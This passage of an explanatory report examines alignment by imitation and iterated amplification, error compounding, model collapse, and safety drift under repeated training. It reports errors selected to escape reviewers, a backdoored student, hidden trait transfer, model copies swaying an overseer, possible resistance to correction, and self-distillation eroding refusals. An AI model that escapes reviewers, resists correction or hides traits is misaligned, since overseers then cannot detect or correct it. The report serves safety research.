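Yudkowsky saw an advantage in imitation. Suppose a model's task is to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to rule out that it also does something harmful, such as secretly sending radio signals by manipulating the computer's memory. Training on the test result rewards any program that passes, even a harmful one. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would have no hidden purpose that the programmer lacked.

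But Yudkowsky asked how quickly this protection would weaken as the copy became less exact. He thought the kind of difference mattered more than its size. A copy exactly like the person but slightly less intelligent might still be safe, while one that people merely couldn't tell apart from the original would offer no protection against harm they couldn't detect.

He also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It would be harder to build a Go program whose games scholars couldn't tell from a historical master's than to build one that beats him. A system able to imitate a person exactly would need all of that person's abilities as well as its own. It might be so powerful that its developers would already need some other way to make it safe.

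Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but said that his approach could tolerate many mistakes as long as the imperfect copies didn't work towards harmful goals. He hoped to ensure this in two ways. The first was informed oversight, in which several copies working together would form a smarter overseer and examine both what a weaker model did and how it arrived at it. The second was to study worst-case behaviour by searching for situations in which a model was likely to cause harm, or for proof that it wouldn't. Christiano considered both problems hard, and said that he would largely give up on the approach if someone convinced him that either was impossible to solve.

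Later evidence supports Yudkowsky's claim that exact imitation is difficult. Stanton and colleagues couldn't achieve it even when the student had the same design as its teacher and direct access to the teacher's probabilities. Yudkowsky's comparison with Go also fits AlphaGo Zero, which was worse at predicting expert moves than a network trained on human games but beat that network easily. But these results don't show that an exact imitator would have to be dangerously capable. The image classifiers in Stanton's experiments failed to match their teachers because of how they were trained, not because they lacked capacity.

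No one has measured how quickly safety declines as a student copies its overseer less exactly, and there probably isn't a single rate. The students that corrected their weak supervisors' errors improved by departing from what they were taught. The student with the backdoor became safer on most requests but more dangerous on a few. Both results support Yudkowsky's view that the kind of difference matters, though neither involved a system as capable as the ones he had in mind.

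Subliminal learning shows that an overseer who only reads the training data can miss what the student learns from it, which strengthens Christiano's case for also examining the model's internal workings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence that this examination could help. The researchers gave teachers their traits by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations, a technique called steering. Every student's activations shifted in a similar direction, even when the trait didn't appear in its behaviour. But the researchers knew which direction to look for, and an overseer searching for an unknown trait would not.

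There is less evidence on worst-case behaviour. Most of the experiments described here measure average accuracy or agreement, but Christiano's plan depends on what happens in rare cases that barely affect these averages. As the previous section described, people can find more flaws with a model's help than alone, but that falls far short of showing that no serious flaws remain.

### Errors selected to escape reviewers

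Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider using AI agents to research how to make later systems safe. They argue that training these agents on human approval makes their remaining errors harder to find. Much of this research has no clear standard of success, and people often misjudge it in consistent ways. If reviewers reward whatever looks correct, training removes only the errors they notice.

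Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Half are obvious, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those. The other half are subtle, and reviewers catch 10 per cent. Suppose also that training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 45 |
| Errors reviewers find | 50 | 9 |
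| Errors reviewers miss | 50 | 41 |

The model has improved, but much less than it seems. Reviewers find 82 per cent fewer errors, while the number they miss has fallen by only 18 per cent. They might reasonably conclude that the model needs less supervision, although they now miss more than four-fifths of its errors. The result could be worse if training also taught the model to make obvious errors less noticeable.

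Bowkis and colleagues add that models make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent testing whether another model will deceive its developers might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so having several of them check an answer may provide less reassurance than it appears to.

This argument is based on how training works, not on experimental results, and it applies less directly to pure imitation. If a student copies everything an overseer does, and nobody selects for approval, training doesn't particularly favour errors that the overseer would miss. But most of the methods in this report's earlier examples also select answers by filtering them, ranking them or rewarding the ones a judge prefers. When people or models do the judging, selection favours whatever convinces them, whether or not it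 is correct. An answer key or a proof checker limits this problem, because a wrong answer can't pass just by being persuasive.

### Fewer examples, fewer checks

Every human answer gives some evidence of what people want. A method that needs fewer human samples therefore gives people fewer chances to notice that the student has learned the wrong thing. In Constitutional AI, for example, if the feedback model misinterpreted a written principle, the mistake could affect every comparison based on that principle.

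The number of decisions a reviewer checks limits how low an error rate they can establish. If they find no errors in n randomly chosen decisions, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 500 decisions without an error, the rate could still be about 0.6 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 error-free decisions.

Random checks are an inefficient way to find rare dangers. If 0.2 per cent of decisions are dangerous, a random sample would need about 1.5 million decisions to include 3,000 dangerous ones. If people can identify the dangerous cases in advance, they can review 3,000 of them directly. Some of the human effort that distillation saves in training could go into these targeted checks, though they would cover only the dangers people had thought to look for and the errors they could recognise.

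## Do errors grow or shrink over repeated rounds?

Iterated amplification trains each new student on answers that the current student helped produce. One mistake can therefore cause several in the next round unless something removes it first.

### How errors compound

Suppose an assisted answer needs m sub-answers from copies of the student, and a single wrong one is enough to spoil it. Training then adds a further error d, because the student copies the assisted answers imperfectly. If the student currently gets a share e of its answers wrong, and its mistakes are independent, the share in the next round is

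e′ = 1 − (1 − e)ᵐ + d.

With three sub-answers, a training error of 1 per cent and a starting rate of 1 per cent, the error rate rises to about 4 per cent after one round, 12 per cent after two and 34 per cent after three. Each round roughly triples the rate while it is low. After five rounds, nearly every answer is wrong.

Both sources of error appeared in Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiment on permutations and other algorithmic tasks. At each level of splitting, assisted answers were slightly less accurate than the student's own answers one level below, because each assisted answer depended on several of those being correct. The student was also less accurate than the assisted answers it was learning to copy.

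The damage depends heavily on the training error. The experiment had five levels of difficulty. Permutation questions at the first level needed no help, and those at each higher level needed two sub-answers from copies. By the formula, a training error of 0.1 per cent leads to about 3 per cent wrong answers at the fifth level, and an error of 1 per cent leads to 28 per cent.

The expert program could also catch some mistakes. It answered with a question mark when the sub-answers contradicted each other. To find the shortest path between two points, it compared two suggested first steps, checked that each was next to the starting point, and kept the better one. The formula assumes no such checks. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, says that iterated amplification crucially assumes errors don't keep accumulating.

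### Voting among copies

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. Three copies of the student discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails independently with probability e, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

3e² − 2e³.

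Replacing every sub-answer in the example with a majority vote of three copies keeps the error rate near 1.1 per cent, and almost all of that error comes from the latest round of training. But the vote works only if the copies are fairly reliable. If each copy has an error rate of e, three voted sub-answers have a combined error of about 9e², which is smaller than e only when e is below one ninth. With the 1 per cent training error included, the threshold is about 11 per cent. A student that starts with a 10 per cent error rate slowly recovers, while one that starts at 12 per cent gets worse every round. If training adds more than about 2.9 per cent error per round, the vote can't keep the error rate down, whatever the starting rate.

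Many real questions have no single right answer to vote for. Christiano gave the example of a student that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies that chose different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1 per cent. Tasks with many steps are harder, because three sensible copies may have three different plans. Following one copy's first step means relying on that copy for the rest, unless all three can agree on a plan.

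Christiano also assumed that the copies have similar abilities, since a much cleverer malicious copy could sway the others. Voting makes the system more reliable but less capable, because time spent on discussion leaves less time for the problem itself. Splitting questions does the opposite. Christiano hoped that alternating the two would improve both reliability and capability, which he considered plausible but far from certain.

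### Errors that every copy shares

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows the vote's error rate in the example, in per cent, when all copies share some of their errors.

| Share of errors common to all copies | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A tenth | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Half | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 15 |
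| All | 1.0 | 4.0 | 12 | 34 | 72 |

Once more than about a sixth of the errors are shared, the error rate no longer settles at a low level. Voting also does harm on questions the student usually gets wrong, as it does in self-training on majority votes.

The 2018 essay *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* develops this into an objection to the whole method. At high levels of amplification, the person relies on copies to summarise information and predict consequences. The copies can control the outcome without conspiring if they all share a bias and are able to influence the person. Selection can create that ability. If the person stops searching as soon as one copy offers an appealing plan, training favours whatever produces appealing plans fastest. After a few rounds, the tools for detecting the problem may have the same fault.

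The essay also points out that each new system takes on harder tasks and has more power than the last. Even if a student perfectly inherits its teacher's good behaviour on the old tasks, it may not behave well on the new ones.

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. The announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, listed possible obstacles, including errors that amplification makes worse and that people can't easily control. One commenter argued that every gain in ability would reduce alignment, and that larger gains would reduce it more. Another questioned the comparison with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. In a board game, a fixed rule determines the winner without error, so each round starts from a reliable result, but a person whose information comes from the student has no such rule.

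Defenders of the method gave two replies in the discussion of the essay. The first was that the student doesn't need to learn a person's values exactly, only to be helpful and to keep the person in control, an attitude called corrigibility. A student with slightly wrong values might resist correction, but one that is slightly wrong about how to help would probably still accept it, so later rounds could repair the error. The commenter who explained this also warned that corrigibility might be as hard to learn as values. The second reply was that amplification divides work into pieces that people can understand and inspect, although the work becomes harder to inspect once a student has learned to give the final answer directly.

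Hubinger describes a version with a safeguard similar to informed oversight, in which the amplified overseer examines the student whenever its training target changes. But the copies that help the overseer may have the fault it is looking for. The safeguard therefore works better against errors that arise in the latest round of training than against those that every copy has inherited.

### How often would people have to step in?

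Suppose that people can bring the error rate back to 1 per cent whenever they intervene. In the example without voting, they would have to intervene after every round to keep the rate below 5 per cent, or after every second round to keep it below 15 per cent. With voting and half of the errors common to all copies, intervening after every second round would keep the rate just under 5 per cent. With voting and fully independent copies, people wouldn't need to intervene.

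People could instead correct some of the assisted answers in every round before the student trains on them. Since each round roughly triples the errors, they would need to fix more than two thirds of them to stop the growth. Fixing 80 per cent would hold the error rate at about 2.4 per cent. In the summarisation experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people who had a model's critiques found 45 per cent of the planted flaws. Fixing only that share of errors would let the error rate climb to about 48 per cent.

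Having someone review every training answer would also use up most of the human effort that amplification is meant to save. Checking a small sample can show that the error rate has risen, but it leaves the other answers uncorrected. Corrections can also come too late. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

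### What happens when models train only on each other's output?

Other research studies models trained on text or images from earlier models, with no expert or search to improve the data between rounds. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the damage that builds up over generations "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses rare kinds of data. By late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually has much less variety.

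The simplest example uses a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which is fully described by its mean and its variance σ². Draw 100 numbers from the curve, estimate the mean and variance from them, draw 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. Each estimate of the variance is right on average. But the estimates multiply, and a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves only 99 per cent of the original. With n numbers per round, the typical variance after t rounds is about

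σ² exp[−t/(n − 1)].

For n = 100, that is 36 per cent of the original variance after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. The mean also drifts, because each round adds a random error whose expected square is σ²/n. After 100 rounds, the expected squared error equals the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues prove that over endless rounds, the variance falls to zero with probability 1 while the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit.

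Rare outcomes disappear much sooner. If an outcome occurs once in a million documents and the next model trains on a random million, the training set has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. If each model learned only from the latest set, that outcome would then be lost permanently.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on text from Wikipedia. Each generation trained on continuations written by the previous one. The models still learned part of the task, but performance got worse, and later generations produced some text that the original model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The models generated text by searching for likely continuations, which reduces variety even without sampling error, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the damage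 came from repeated training alone.

### Keeping old data and adding new data

In these experiments, each generation's data mostly replaced the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead kept the original data and every later generation's output, and found that the models no longer collapsed.

The bell curve shows why. If each round adds 100 numbers to the collection, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the total at round t. Its error adds at most σ²/(nt²) to the expected squared error of the mean, and the total can't exceed

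(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64 σ²/n.

With n = 100, the squared error therefore stays below 1.7 per cent of the original variance if the batches accumulate, but reaches 100 per cent after 100 rounds if each batch replaces the last. Even when the batches accumulate, the error never shrinks, because the later batches contain no new information about the original curve.

New human data can make it shrink. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study the case where each batch mixes real and generated data and nobody can tell them apart. They prove that the estimates approach the truth as long as a fixed share of every batch is real, however small. The share can even fall towards zero if it does so slowly enough. For batches of equal size, the condition is that the sum of

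(real share in batch t) / t

over all batches is infinite. A share that falls as 1/ln t meets this condition, but one that falls as 1/√t doesn't.

The improvement can be extremely slow. When more than half of each batch is real, the error falls as quickly as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. If only 10 per cent is real, halving the mean squared error takes 32 times as much data, and if only 1 per cent is real, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. In simulations with 10 per cent real data, the error rose by 25 per cent before it began to fall. When between 5 and 10 per cent of the data is real, removing all the generated data from a collection of a million samples would help about as much as having a thousand times more data.

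Their experiment with an image generator mostly agreed with the theory. With some real images in every round, the generator stayed better than its first version. With none, it never improved, but it didn't keep getting worse indefinitely. Contrary to the theory, the improvement eventually stopped when the share of real images was small.

### The dispute over model collapse

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. If a developer keeps all the old data and adds only generated data, the model could meet this definition even though its error stays bounded, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues wouldn't count it as collapsed. *A Probabilistic Perspective on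 Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages over many runs are the wrong measure, because a developer usually does only one. In a single run, variety can disappear with near certainty.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, calculate how long total collapse would take. If a model chooses among N equally likely outcomes and each generation trains on D samples, the expected number of generations is proportional to D ln N. With a million samples per generation and a thousand outcomes, total collapse would take millions of generations, so it is no present threat in this model. But they note that rare information disappears much faster, and that this loss may matter more.

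More pessimistic papers have continued to appear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), keeping old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that an approximation in how image generators are trained and sampled is enough to cause gradual drift, even when every round includes fresh data.

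Repetition can also help. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simple networks that learn from one another's output over generations and settle on a more regular, structured dataset. This is an improvement if the underlying pattern is regular, but the same process would erase real exceptions.

This does not mean that distillation in general leads to collapse, because in most of the methods discussed earlier something such as an answer key, a search or a person adds information or computation between rounds. However, selecting answers can speed up the loss of variety. Voting stops independent errors from growing, but it also removes correct answers that are in the minority. Suppose a model uses one valid method 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and each new model trains on the majority choice among three samples.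 The first method's share rises to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent over five rounds. This effect probably partly explains why responses became less varied when Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models had judged themselves.

### What stops the drift?

The table compares four remedies. The percentages come from the example with three sub-answers per answer and a training error of 1 per cent.

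| Remedy | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human samples | The error keeps shrinking in the bell-curve example | Progress is very slow if most new data comes from models |
| A verifier that rejects 90 per cent of wrong answers and no right ones | The error rate settles near 1.4 per cent from any start below about 60 per cent | Any kind of error that it never catches keeps growing |
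| A vote of three independent copies | The error rate settles near 1.1 per cent from any start below about 11 per cent | Copies often make the same mistakes |
| Keeping the original data | The error stays bounded in the bell-curve example | Old answers don't cover new, harder questions |

The last weakness matters most for amplification, which aims to answer questions that people couldn't answer in the original data. When a verifier exists, it is the remedy that tolerates the most error. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines a verifier with retained data. In each round, the system generates many new questions and selects those that target the current model's weaknesses. A strong, verified source then supplies the answers. The next model starts from the same base model and trains on all the verified data collected so far, so it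 doesn't inherit the previous model's weights or wrong answers.

Using several different models may also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that diversity among models reduces the narrowing of what they know. Different models probably also share fewer errors than copies of one model, which would make a vote among them more useful.

### Does good behaviour survive repeated training?

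Most multi-round experiments measure only accuracy. Those that also measure safety or honesty use self-training or learning from preferences rather than an amplified overseer, but they show that these qualities and accuracy do not always improve together.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) present the clearest case in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models on only 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. In their self-distillation setup, the teacher's only extra information was a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", and the student became the new teacher after every update.

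Qwen3's compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31 to 97 per cent, and Phi-4's rose from 26 to 94 per cent. Their scores in school-level mathematics and in following instructions didn't fall, so an ordinary test of ability would not have detected the change. Compliance didn't rise when the original model remained the teacher throughout, which suggests that the repetition caused the increase.

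The researchers suggest that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and that each new teacher adds to the change. Suppose a model is 999 times as likely to begin with a refusal as with anything else, and each round multiplies the odds of a different beginning by 1.5. After 17 rounds, the model is about equally likely to begin with a refusal or with something else. A fixed teacher would give the student only the first of these shifts.

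These figures are worst cases, because the researchers reported the stage of training with the most harmful behaviour, after excluding models that had started to produce nonsense. Harmless training requests chosen at random didn't cause the effect, but harmless requests selected for their effect did. The effect was stronger in larger models. It was weaker when a simulated user praised the models' refusals, but Qwen3's compliance still reached 64 per cent.

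Self-training on useful tasks can also weaken safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a model that set itself problems and learned from solving them became less safe. It gave safe responses 63.5 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning, and 52.25 per cent after ordinary training on the same kind of self-generated data.

*SAHOO* (2026) tested repeated self-improvement with limits on how far the model's behaviour could drift. Programming and mathematics improved by 16 to 18 per cent. Truthfulness improved by only 3.8 per cent, and the model drifted more for each unit of that improvement. The researchers suggest stopping after five to seven cycles. They didn't test the method without the limits, so it isn't clear how much the limits helped.

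Outside judgements can reverse a harmful trend, but it may take several rounds. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) followed a bias through five rounds of learning from preferences. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked new answers from the best model so far, and the researchers added these rankings to the earlier ones. They then trained a new reward model on all the rankings and used it to retrain the original model. The bias grew rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and was largely under control in the fifth. By then, the training also improved answer quality less.
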